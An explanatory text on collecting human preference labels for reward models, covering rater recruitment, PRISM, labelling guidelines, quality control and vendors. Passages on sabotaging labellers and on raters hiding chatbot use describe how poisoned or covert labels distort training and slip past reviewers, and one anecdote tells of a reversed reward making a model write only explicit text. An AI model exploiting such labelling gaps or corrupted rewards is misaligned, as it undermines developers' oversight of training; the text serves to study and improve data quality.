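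Scoring candidates by topic can separate dissent from carelessness, which the overall score can't do. A dissenter and a careless candidate who shares the researchers' view can both match the researchers on 64% of all comparisons. But the careless candidate scores about 64% on every topic, while the dissenter scores 85% on ordinary questions and 15% on political ones. With this breakdown, a team can reject the careless candidate and then decide openly whether it wants the dissenter.

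Some projects should not keep labellers who disagree with the intended standard, even if they are sincere. For example, if the standard says that a summary must not add facts, a labeller who prefers added facts won't provide useful ratings. The case for keeping dissenters is strongest where the developer has no settled standard or wants the model to suit people with differing views.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that recruiting labellers is like recruiting for a survey, and that a narrow pool risks amplifying bias in the model. They advise teams to define the population they want to represent, set quotas for its groups and recruit through several channels. Teams that record labellers' backgrounds can also give extra weight to groups they recruited too few of. Employers may not be free to do all of this; Ouyang and colleagues report that, for legal reasons, they could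 not hire contractors on demographic criteria. They asked candidates about topics and cultural groups instead, but this was a weak substitute because candidates assessed themselves and wanted the job.

### What PRISM found about who is asked

The largest attempt to recruit raters in the way Xu and colleagues recommend came a year earlier. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a site that supplies research participants. They matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to stop Europe and North America from dominating. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average.

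Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then held up to six conversations, two on anything they liked, two on something important to them and two on a subject that people around them would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. They gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted people's own views. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

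Participants broadly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average importance ratings for these qualities fell between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed much less on whether a model should reflect their values. The average rating was 54 and the standard deviation 26, so roughly two thirds of participants gave ratings between 28 and 80.

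How a team is selected therefore matters more than how large it is. If a developer picked 40 PRISM participants at random, their average on the question about values would fall within about four points of 54 about two-thirds of the time. The average could be much further off if the 40 were mostly young graduates from two hiring channels who had all passed a test of agreement with the same researchers, and hiring another 400 like them would not correct this.

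Participants' backgrounds also affected what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and found that some topics were more common among particular groups, even after allowing for the type of conversation, although every topic attracted a mixture of people. Anthropic's crowdworkers and Meta's Llama 2 labellers wrote their own prompts, so in projects like those the choice of labellers affects which prompts the reward model is trained on as well as which answers are preferred.

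PRISM gives a reason to collect conversations rather than only ask people what they value. After each conversation, participants rated how much various qualities had influenced their choice of model, and these ratings correlated only weakly with the preferences they had stated in an earlier survey. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain some of the mismatch.

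The organisation Meedan, whose research director co-wrote the paper, sums up its lesson as "it matters who is asked". The spread in the survey answers supports that much more strongly for questions of value than for accuracy or fluency. But differences between individuals don't show that nationality or age would predict a particular person's answer. The sample also remained disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

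### Careless and deliberately bad labels

A labeller who passes a fair test can still do poor work later, most simply by clicking without reading. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 22 September, an anonymous contractor who had trained models for various AI companies said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer, to sabotage the training. Nobody else in the article confirms this account.

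Deliberately wrong labels lower accuracy twice as much as random ones. Suppose labellers normally pick the right answer 84% of the time, which is 34 points better than a coin toss. If 10% of the labels come from people who click at random, accuracy falls to about 81%, which cuts the margin over a coin toss by a tenth. If they come from people who judge as well as everyone else but deliberately choose the opposite, accuracy falls to about 77%, which cuts the margin by a fifth.

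In both cases the better answer still wins on average, and the contractor wondered how much difference one rater made when hundreds of others were rating too. But the others can outvote a saboteur only if they label the same comparison or similar ones, and most InstructGPT comparisons had a single label. On a rare subject, one bad labeller may supply most of the labels the reward model learns from, and a policy of keeping the most prolific workers gives even more influence to someone who clicks through quickly.

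Teams usually look for careless work by mixing in check items, which are comparisons with an agreed answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a method that needs no agreed answers, designed for feedback from a chatbot's unsupervised users. Each comparison shows one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. People who read the responses should favour the stronger model more often than not, while people who don't will favour each about equally. A statistical model estimates each person's attentiveness from their choices, and the developer trains only on labels from attentive users.

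The method needs a fairly long record of each labeller's choices. If attentive people favour the stronger model 70% of the time, someone clicking at random has a 17% chance of reaching that rate over ten comparisons. Over a hundred, the chance is about one in 25,000. A consistent saboteur would stand out even more because they would favour the weaker model.

Even a long record doesn't prove good judgement. If the stronger model tends to write longer answers, a labeller who always picks the longer one will look more attentive than one who reads carefully and prefers the weaker model's shorter answers. The filter would then strengthen a shared bias toward length while appearing to clean the data.

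### Raters who use AI

Most of Cox's article is about people who had chatbots do their work. It draws on internal documents, anonymous workers and a company statement, which support different parts of the story.

The internal documents show that the people running OpenAI's labelling work took contractors' use of AI seriously. According to one, there were more than ten thousand contractors across certain projects. Another sets rules for contractors who review other contractors' work. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. They also may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They must judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead of a single clue, and must not tell the person why they are suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

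The claims about how often this happens come from anonymous workers. Cox spoke to three people doing work for OpenAI, two of whom said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 20%. Another admitted to using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

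Two of the contractors in the article worked for Mercor, a training-data firm. A Mercor spokesperson said the company's contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. This fits the workers' account of dismissals, but the spokesperson gave no numbers and did not confirm any particular case.

Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. The first two clues appear only when a labeller has written something, such as a critique or a reason for a choice. If the task is only to pick the better answer, a labeller could paste both answers into a chatbot, wait a few minutes and copy its choice, leaving almost nothing for a reviewer to find.

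Labellers who secretly rely on chatbots could look unusually consistent in agreement checks, because language models can agree with each other more often than people do. Their labels might not be bad, since the language models in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* matched human coders better than crowdworkers did.

When labellers consult a chatbot, the developer no longer knows which labels reflect human judgement. It could have bought AI labels directly, probably for less money. If many labellers consult the same chatbot, its mistakes become a shared bias that looks like independent human agreement. If the chatbot is an earlier version of the model in training, the new model learns partly from the earlier version's labels on answers similar to its own.

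### Pay, time pressure and unclear standards

Labellers can produce bad labels even when they work in good faith. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not had enough training. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one way workers lack control over their work, and argues that this lack of control leads to lower output and riskier AI systems.

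These are workers' own judgements about data work in general, from a survey by a union that campaigns for them. The survey didn't measure whether labels improved when people had more time, but workers are in a good position to know whether they finished reading. A labeller who needs six minutes to check two long answers and has only four will have to guess, probably from whatever is quickest to see, such as length or formatting. If everyone on a project takes the same shortcut, time pressure produces a shared bias as well as random error.

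Pay is less directly linked to label quality. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Low pay plausibly makes people hurry or leave, but the survey does not compare the work of better- and worse-paid labellers. The contractor who admitted to using AI told Cox about boredom rather than money, and felt "no joy in the work".

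InstructGPT's labellers seem to have had better conditions. In an anonymous survey, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made their task clear, and 17 agreed that the pay was fair, while the other two were neutral. The survey was voluntary, and the unhappiest labellers may have left or not replied. The labellers still often disagreed with one another, so clear instructions and fair pay evidently aren't enough to make people choose alike.

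A rule against telling contractors why a reviewer suspects them of using AI makes sense if they are cheating, but it also prevents an honest contractor who writes like a chatbot from finding out what to change. A developer can reduce this harm by keeping only its fraud checks secret and explaining ordinary mistakes fully.

Developers could also pay labellers directly for careful work, if they could recognise it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that reward-model training usually assumes labellers behave as the Bradley–Terry formula or a similar model describes. It proposes that developers test how well their labellers fit this assumption and give them incentives to fit it better.

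### What developers disclose about their raters

Outsiders can rarely check any of this for a current commercial model. Chalkidis graded how fully the public documents for six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) answered ten questions, from 0 for no information to 4 for complete. Only early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama came with detailed information.

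After InstructGPT, OpenAI published nothing more about how it hired or prepared labellers for its GPT models, up to and including GPT-5 in August 2025. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said that it works with several data platforms, which are responsible for engaging and managing the workers. Chalkidis found nothing on the subject for Gemma or Qwen. He suggests that developers may have wanted to protect commercial secrets, but also that they may have had little new to report about human feedback and come to rely more on AI feedback.

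Academic papers also often omit details about how their data was labelled. Geiger and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 machine-learning papers from 2013 to 2018, across the sciences and humanities. Of the 45 that used new human labels, 42% did not identify the labellers, 69% gave no information about pay and 84% gave none about training. Only six reported that more than one person had labelled each item, and three of those six gave a measure of agreement.

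Later papers on language technology do better on some points. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set, the model matched the researchers' consensus about as often as two of their human annotators matched each other. The papers described how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of tasks, but described training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for 34.1%. These rates may overstate how well the field reports its methods, since the team searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mention human annotation.

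The field's main conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022, but disclosure did not clearly jump afterwards. Both before and after, papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail about recruitment, pay, training and quality control than papers that used them to build datasets. When a paper reports that people preferred a new model, readers often can't find out who those people were, let alone whether they also supplied its training labels.

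## Writing the labelling guidelines

Knowing who the raters were helps little without knowing what the developer told them to prefer. Most papers omit the guidelines, but OpenAI published its own, in full or in long excerpts, for several early projects, so outsiders can see how its guidelines changed between projects.

The writer of a guideline has to decide which qualities count and which takes priority when two conflict. The writer also has to decide whether labellers may declare a tie, how they should handle a prompt they can't interpret, what they should ignore and what outside help they may use. If the guideline leaves any of these questions open, each labeller answers it alone.

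### Criteria, and what happens when they conflict

The summarisation instructions that Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 consist of four bullet points, supplemented by about 100 comparisons the team labelled itself. A good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own. A bad one includes information that isn't in the text. None of the four points mentions copying, so a labeller who rewarded sentences lifted from the post was following the instructions, and the trained models learned to copy.

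A single line in a guideline can have a large effect. In another task, the same team asked labellers to choose the happiest continuation of a story and to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A bug then reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. By the time they noticed, the model was writing only sexually explicit text, even when the story's opening was innocent.

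A year later, Stiennon and colleagues listed six criteria for a summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. They gave more weight to the earlier ones, but told labellers that there were no hard rules for trading them off and that they would learn how to do it from practice and feedback. In the post about the first date, the essence could be the girl or the young man's inexperience, and the list doesn't settle which. Labellers therefore had to learn much of the standard from feedback, which is harder to publish than a list of criteria.

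Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, cut the main criteria to coverage, accuracy and coherence. Under their definition of coverage, a summary lost credit for including trivial details as well as for missing important ones. A fourth criterion, abstraction, rewarded describing larger themes over listing events. It applied mainly to summaries of long stretches of a book, and labellers decided for themselves how much it mattered.

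Ouyang and colleagues' instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT contain a much more explicit rule for conflicts. Evaluators should usually prefer a truthful and harmless answer to a more helpful one. They should choose the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes field such as medicine or law.

Suppose someone asks what to pack for a hiking trip in Iceland in June. One answer gives a full list but wrongly includes a torch for dark nights, which Iceland doesn't have in June. The other is accurate but names only three items. Under the rule, the full list wins. If the question were which medicines are safe to combine, and the fuller answer contained an error, the shorter answer would win. Two evaluators using the rule would be answering the same question, though they could still disagree about what counts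 as "much" or "slightly".

InstructGPT's labellers were told to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Suppose a restaurant owner asks for ten glowing reviews to post under invented names. One answer supplies them, and the other declines and suggests asking real customers. Raters who followed the instructions perfectly would choose the fake reviews when labelling training data and the refusal in the evaluation.

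Ouyang and colleagues write that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which depends on the application. They add that a model that learned to refuse might also refuse harmless requests. These are fair reasons for waiting, but because OpenAI waited, even perfect agreement among the training labellers would not have shown that the labels expressed what the company wanted.

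### Ties, unclear prompts, length and outside help

The InstructGPT instructions allowed ties but discouraged evaluators from declaring them too readily. If two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, evaluators had to judge which was more likely to harm the end user. They could declare a tie only if they couldn't tell from the task.

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues removed the tie option so that labellers would have to choose and would look harder for small differences. In 22% of the samples, labellers still disagreed and their choices averaged roughly zero, and the team left these effective ties out of training. The forced choice was still informative, because if three labellers all lean slightly toward the same answer, the average shows a slight preference, whereas all three might have chosen a tie if they had the option.

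*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept this format for a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Labellers chose among six strengths of preference, ranging from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", and gave a reason in one or two sentences. They could also choose a seventh option if neither answer was valid. If even one labeller chose it, the team discarded the comparison.

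Guidelines also need a rule for unclear prompts. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. This avoids labels that are little more than guesses, but it leaves little data for training a reward model to recognise a good reply to such a prompt. In the final evaluation, the team counted a request for clarification as helpful if the instruction was too confusing to follow.

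Length is the most obvious thing a labeller might need to discount. Wu and colleagues asked labellers to imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its own length, and to choose the one that had used its budget better. A summary of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) could then beat one of 200 that contained more information. The team found that length had an insignificant effect on judged quality. Under this rule, the developer rather than the labeller decides how long a summary should be, in this case by setting fixed upper limits.

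In the HelpSteer3 guidelines, Wang and colleagues encouraged labellers to check claims with an internet search but banned them from using language models. Labellers judging code also had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an established style, and those working in languages other than English had to penalise answers in the wrong language.

### Whose view the labels should express

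All these rules assume that labellers should apply someone else's standard. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call such guidelines prescriptive. A social media company needs them to enforce a single content policy. Under descriptive guidelines, labellers give their own views, which a researcher needs in order to study how views of hate speech differ. Röttger and colleagues mainly criticise datasets whose makers never chose between the two, because the labels then neither follow one standard nor clearly show the range of views.

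The choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines affects what a team should do when labellers disagree. If the guideline is prescriptive, either a labeller has misapplied it or it is inadequate, and the team can fix both problems. With a descriptive guideline, the disagreement may be what the team wanted to record, so a low kappa is not evidence of poor work.

Each approach has drawbacks. Whoever chooses the standard for a prescriptive guideline may do so without consulting the people it affects, though writing it down at least lets others see it and object. A descriptive project needs enough people to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of toxic language that collected labels from 641 people but could cover only 15 examples. Taking a majority vote afterwards would discard the minority views that a descriptive project sets out to collect.

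Röttger and colleagues also tested how much written guidance raters need to apply a shared standard. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and the third made the same judgement with only a short definition. The table gives each group's agreement rate and its Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

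| Instructions | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines seem to have changed which posts received which label much more than they changed the overall balance of labels. Calculating back from the kappas and other published figures, the rarer label made up about 17% of labels in the group with detailed guidelines and about 20% in the other two. It is therefore unlikely that the detailed guidelines raised agreement by leading everyone to give nearly every post the same label.

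The short definition had no measurable effect. People who had it agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions, and the same posts tended to divide both groups. Choosing between two chatbot answers is a different task from spotting hate speech, so the size of the effect may differ. But labellers who get only a few lines of guidelines, without examples and feedback, will probably apply their personal tastes rather than the developer's standard.

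Preference guidelines often mix the descriptive and prescriptive approaches. The PRISM project was descriptive and gave participants no definition of a good answer. OpenAI's summarisation work was prescriptive, since the researchers' own judgement was the standard. The InstructGPT evaluation instructions are mostly prescriptive, but evaluators decide borderline cases by which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is a matter of personal taste. No guideline can cover every case, so labellers will always have to fill gaps with their own judgement, as Röttger and colleagues accept. A team that knows which comparisons its labellers settled this way can at least avoid treating those labels as applications of its standard.

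### One choice, several scores or a list of faults

A single overall choice is quick to make, and the usual training method needs labels in that form. But the labeller has to weigh every criterion at once, and the label doesn't record how they did so. Ziegler and colleagues found this difficult even when they did the labelling themselves. When all four summaries had faults, picking the best meant deciding which fault mattered least, and people labelling in good faith didn't decide consistently.

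Separate scores let a labeller judge one quality at a time. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first of NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, labellers scored each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines define each attribute and every rating level, with worked examples. Definitions like these can make scores depend less on taste. When Stiennon and colleagues had summaries scored for accuracy from 1 to 7, a summary could score no higher than 5 if it included any statement that wasn't in the post, however minor. Labellers can usually agree on whether a summary contains an invented detail, even if they disagree about how much it matters.

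Collecting more scores per response doesn't necessarily produce a better reward model. In HelpSteer2 (Wang et al.), a model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4 on RewardBench, and one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. The difference is small and comes from one benchmark, but the result gives no reason to pay for four extra scores if the only goal is a reward model. The extra scores are more useful for diagnosis, since they can show a drop in correctness even when a new model wins more comparisons.

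A narrower design has raters judge one rule at a time. Amelia Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind used it in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow. They wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be a person. Raters tried to get Sparrow to break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. It broke the rules 8% of the time under this pressure. Each label is about a specific rule, and the developer can add a rule without redefining what makes an answer good. But a dull or useless answer may break no rules, so the team also collected ordinary preference comparisons.

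Labellers also have to be able to apply a rule to what is in front of them. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, including whether the answer contained violent content, denigrated a protected group or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

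Ziegler and colleagues proposed asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of choosing between several. Two people who disagree about the worst fault may still accept that each has found a real one, so their work is easier to check. Early attempts to train on such descriptions did poorly. Wu and colleagues, for example, had labellers highlight passages that were inaccurate, incoherent or poor in coverage. Training on these highlights first did not improve their reward models, although they called the work very exploratory and remained enthusiastic about the idea.

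In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained one model to write out a labeller's reason and then name the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a model trained in the same way to name only the better answer. Reasons are still useful to the person revising a guideline, because they can show which criterion a labeller relied on and whether the guideline contains it.

### What a stricter protocol did for a reward model

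Good instructions should lead to a better reward model as well as more agreement. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested this by having people check and relabel existing preference data under three sets of conditions, then training reward models on the results.

In the simplest condition, labellers saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the next, they also saw notes that a language model had written about the comparison. The notes described the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what the user probably wanted, and gave a short guideline for that pair. In the last condition, labellers followed the full protocol, which required them to check facts with a search engine and to use a language model to run and check code. They could consult language models on other tasks, but had to make the final choice themselves.

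| Labelling conditions | Reward model's average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before this labelling | 71.0 |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 |
| With notes and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 |
| Full protocol with tools | 74.2 |

These figures are reward-model scores, which don't directly measure how often labellers agreed. They also come from three different sets of comparisons, because the same people did all the labelling and might have remembered their earlier answers. Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each set and found that scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from the simplest condition could therefore be luck, and the further 0.7 points from the notes is only slightly larger than that difference. The 2.1 points from the full protocol are much harder to dismiss, but the protocol added tools and stricter instructions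 together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped.

The tools are a likely explanation, because about three quarters of the project's comparisons had fairly objective answers. A separate table in the paper measures agreement with the project's existing human labels, not agreement between labellers. People working without language models matched those labels on 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones. With language models, the figures were 87% and 77%. The models' help therefore raised agreement by six percentage points where there was something to check, but by only one point where the choice was a matter of taste.

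However, the existing labels came from the same protocol, so matching them partly shows that people using similar methods reach similar answers. High agreement is even less surprising for the two highest figures in that table, 93% and 84%, because they come from a method that shows language models similar comparisons along with their human labels.

The protocol allows something that OpenAI contractors reportedly lost their jobs for, but here the developer knows about it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data may also miss what minorities want, because labellers followed criteria fixed in advance for each comparison instead of giving their own preferences. Fewer than 20 people did the labelling, including some of the paper's authors.

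### Revising a guideline and testing the revision

The easiest way to find gaps in a guideline is to use it. Before writing theirs, Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labellers to do the same, and talked through the disagreements. They also had a small group try the draft for their scoring scales before giving it to everyone else.

Two raters can follow the same guideline and choose different answers. Suppose their guideline is to choose the more helpful answer, with a note that answers should be accurate and concise. A user tells a chatbot that a call is at 3 pm London time and asks when that is in New York. One answer is "10 am". The other gives the same time but adds that the user should check the date of the call, because the clocks change on different dates and the gap shrinks from five hours to four for a few weeks each year. Ana picks the short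 answer because it is concise, while Ben picks the long one because it is more accurate.

The team could add this rule: *Prefer the shorter answer, unless the longer one contains accurate information that could change what the user does.* Labellers would then prefer the longer answer, because without the extra information a user whose call falls in one of those weeks would dial in an hour early. If the extra text had been about the history of time zones, they would have preferred the shorter answer.

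A rule written around one comparison may fail on others, so the team should test it on new ones. It could randomly divide 20 labellers into two groups, one with the old guideline and one with the new. The groups have to be separate because people who have read the new rule can't forget it. Two people from each group independently label each of 100 comparisons. The researchers settle on their own answers beforehand.

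If labellers agree on 61% of 100 comparisons with the old guideline and 79% with the new one, the 95% margin of error on that 18-point gain is about 12 points, so the real improvement could be from 6 to 30 points. With only 25 comparisons, the margin would be about 25 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance. The team should then read the 21 comparisons on which labellers still disagreed under the new guideline, because some will probably reveal another gap in it.

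Now suppose a colleague suggests a simpler rule: *If both answers are accurate, choose the shorter one.* It also settles the time-zone question, but in favour of "10 am". To see what this does to the data, suppose both answers are accurate in all 100 comparisons, and that the longer answer contains something the user needs in 30 of them. Labellers can apply the simple rule correctly 97% of the time, since they only have to see which answer is shorter. The first revision takes more judgement, so they get it right 88% of the time. With the original guideline, they choose the answer the researchers intended 73% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the results are as follows:

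| Guideline | Two labellers agree | One labeller meets the intended standard | Majority of three meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and concise | 61% | 73% | 82% |
| Shorter, unless the extra information matters | 79% | 88% | 96% |
| Always the shorter | 94% | 69% | 70% |

The simple rule produces by far the highest agreement but the worst labels. Labellers nearly always choose the shorter answer, even when the longer one is better. Because they make the same mistakes, extra votes hardly help. A team that compared drafts of the guidelines by agreement alone would choose the one with this rule. Comparing the labels with the researchers' answers would expose the problem, unless the researchers had used the same shortcut.

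Something similar could happen with a sensible criterion in a real guideline. The HelpSteer3 labellers had to consider whether code contained enough comments. Comments make code easier to read, but they are also much quicker to spot than bugs, so hurried labellers could agree on the better-commented program even when the other works better. No published evidence shows that this happened.

The team should also measure agreement before removing any labels. HelpSteer2 reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw preferences. Keeping only the three most similar labels for each comparison, and dropping comparisons where even those were far apart, raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping comparisons that averaged zero raised it to 0.878. The guideline was the same throughout, so the increase came from filtering. HelpSteer3 reports only a figure from after similar filtering, 0.890, which is weak evidence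 of how well labellers understood their instructions.

Even a careful team can leave a contradiction in its instructions. In a separate test of whether InstructGPT produced toxic text, evaluators also rated how plausibly each output continued a given opening. The instructions first give a scale from 0 to 2, then define scores of 1, 4 and 7, with 1 meaning not at all plausible. Later they use a score of 2 as the mark of a plausible output, though 2 is close to the bottom of the seven-point scale. Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions throughout the project, and the contradiction looks like a leftover from an earlier version.

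## Running the collection: vendors, in-house platforms and feedback to raters

Once the guidelines are ready, the organisers send out thousands of comparisons and have to decide which of the returned labels to trust. Most comparisons go to one labeller, who reads the prompt and the answers and makes a choice. The organisers add check items, which have an agreed answer, to catch labellers who aren't reading. They also give some comparisons to several labellers, a practice called overlap, to measure how often they agree. They use the results to correct labellers, to dismiss some of them, and sometimes to throw out labels.

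### What quality control costs

Suppose a team wants labels on 10,000 comparisons from 40 labellers. Five labellers judge each of 500 comparisons (5%), and one judges each of the rest. Every labeller also gets 15 check items.

| Work | Judgements |
|---|---|
| 9,500 comparisons, one labeller each | 9,500 |
| 500 comparisons, five labellers each | 2,500 |
| 15 check items for each of 40 labellers | 600 |
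| **Total** | **12,600** |

The team pays for 2,600 judgements beyond the 10,000 it needs, or 26% more. At four minutes each, the extra judgements take about 173 hours, not including the time researchers spend writing the check items.

Fifteen check items are enough to catch someone clicking at random. If careful labellers get 90% of them right, a pass mark of 11 would fail about 1% of careful labellers and 94% of random clickers. Comparisons shared between labellers are better for finding weak judges among people who do read the responses. Each labeller would judge about 62 of these. If two labellers normally agree 73% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the team would know each person's agreement rate to within about 8 points, which is enough to identify a labeller at 60% but not one at 68%.

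The 2,000 extra judgements used for overlap could have covered 2,000 new comparisons. For this reason, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison and drew only 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool. Other projects use far more overlap. *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA's dataset of scored answers, used up to five labellers per sample, and its vendor had at least two people review each annotation. *HPSv3* (2025), which covers image preferences, had 9 to 19 people judge each pair, so 10,000 comparisons would take at least 90,000 judgements. It then trained only on pairs where its measure of confidence among those people exceeded 95%, which leaves out the close calls.

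Published label counts usually leave out some of the work involved. Ziegler and colleagues point out that finding good workers takes test questions, and that the vendor discards the work of people who fail. In a short project, the testing and discarded work can easily take more labour than the labels that reach the model.

Teams can save time by asking labellers for several comparisons on the same text. Wu and colleagues timed labellers who judged summaries of passages from novels. Reading a passage took 2.5 minutes and each comparison took 1.5, so a passage with one comparison took four minutes. With three comparisons per passage, the expected time was 2.3 minutes per comparison, but the actual time was 1.8. However, a labeller who misreads the passage can get all three comparisons wrong.

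Discarding suspect labels may not help. HelpSteer2's vendor removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. Stiennon and colleagues tried similar filtering on their training data and found that it generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was better than leaving them out, and excluding labellers with lower agreement rates brought no improvement. But these labellers had already passed a training stage, and the team had dismissed the worst, so results might differ in a project where many labellers click at random.

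### Labels that flow straight into training

Ziegler and colleagues bought their labels from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Their software sent Scale a text with four possible continuations or summaries and received the number of the best one. Scale chose the labellers and handled quality control.

Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labellers. It then used comparisons on which several of them agreed as check items for a larger group of freelancers. A statistical model estimated how reliable each freelancer was, and this estimate helped determine how often that person got a check item. Scale stopped using freelancers who did badly.

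These check items had two weaknesses. They came from the language model before training, so they resembled the real work only at the start, and an attentive freelancer could have learned to spot them as the policy's writing changed. They were also comparisons on which trusted labellers already agreed, so they were easier than average, and any shortcut those labellers shared, such as looking only for copied sentences, would count as correct.

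In the main summarisation runs, labellers judged new summaries from the policy while it was training. The team retrained the reward model 19 times over a run of two million practice summaries, aiming to keep it accurate on the policy's current summaries. The system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with labellers and paused training if labels fell behind.

This continuous collection seems to have helped with summaries, but it made no difference for story continuations. According to the paper's results table, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on labels collected in advance for 64% of Reddit posts, although the introduction gives 71%.

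Continuous collection also made mistakes harder to catch. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered a fall in quality only after training had finished, sometimes long after. They concluded that it would be better to work in batches, collecting labels on one version of the policy and training on them before collecting more on the next. They also wanted labellers to be able to stop training, much as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to stop the production line. Labellers could then have halted the run in which a bug made the model write only sexually explicit text.

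### Batches, a website and a chat room

Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches a year later and built their own labelling website. They found labellers through the freelance site Upwork and two vendors, Lionbridge and Scale. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which gave labellers less reason to rush.

New labellers began with paid practice on a shared set of summaries. On some comparisons, they got immediate feedback showing which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough moved on to the main labelling task.

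Stiennon and colleagues had labellers write down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the original post. Suppose a summary reads, "My friend fell out with her sister and now she won't talk to me." A labeller who hasn't read the post will notice that "she" could be either woman. Someone who has just read it already knows which one is meant, and may not notice the problem. The team found these first impressions helpful for exposing ambiguity, but did not measure how they affected the labels.

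Feedback continued throughout the project. The researchers showed labellers cases where they had disagreed with others, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. Wu and colleagues, who employed many of the same labellers, often had a second labeller comment on the first one's work and let the first reply. These discussions can make labels more consistent, but they can also spread mistaken rules, so researchers need to keep reading them as well as the agreement figures.

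### Did the platform improve the data?

Labeller–researcher agreement on summaries was much higher in the 2020 project than in 2019, even after allowing for chance. The website's effect can't be isolated because too much else changed at the same time. Labellers chose between two summaries instead of four and had more detailed criteria. They received paid practice and regular feedback, and many came from new sources. The language models were larger. The researchers also used only posts from forums that the general public could understand, which probably made the summaries easier to judge.

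In the 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement only on texts the language model produced before training. Freelancers couldn't tell check items from real work among those texts, so the low agreement can't be due to freelancers spotting the check items later. Pressure for quick answers could still explain it, since Scale worked to the same fast schedule even when the team collected all its labels in advance.

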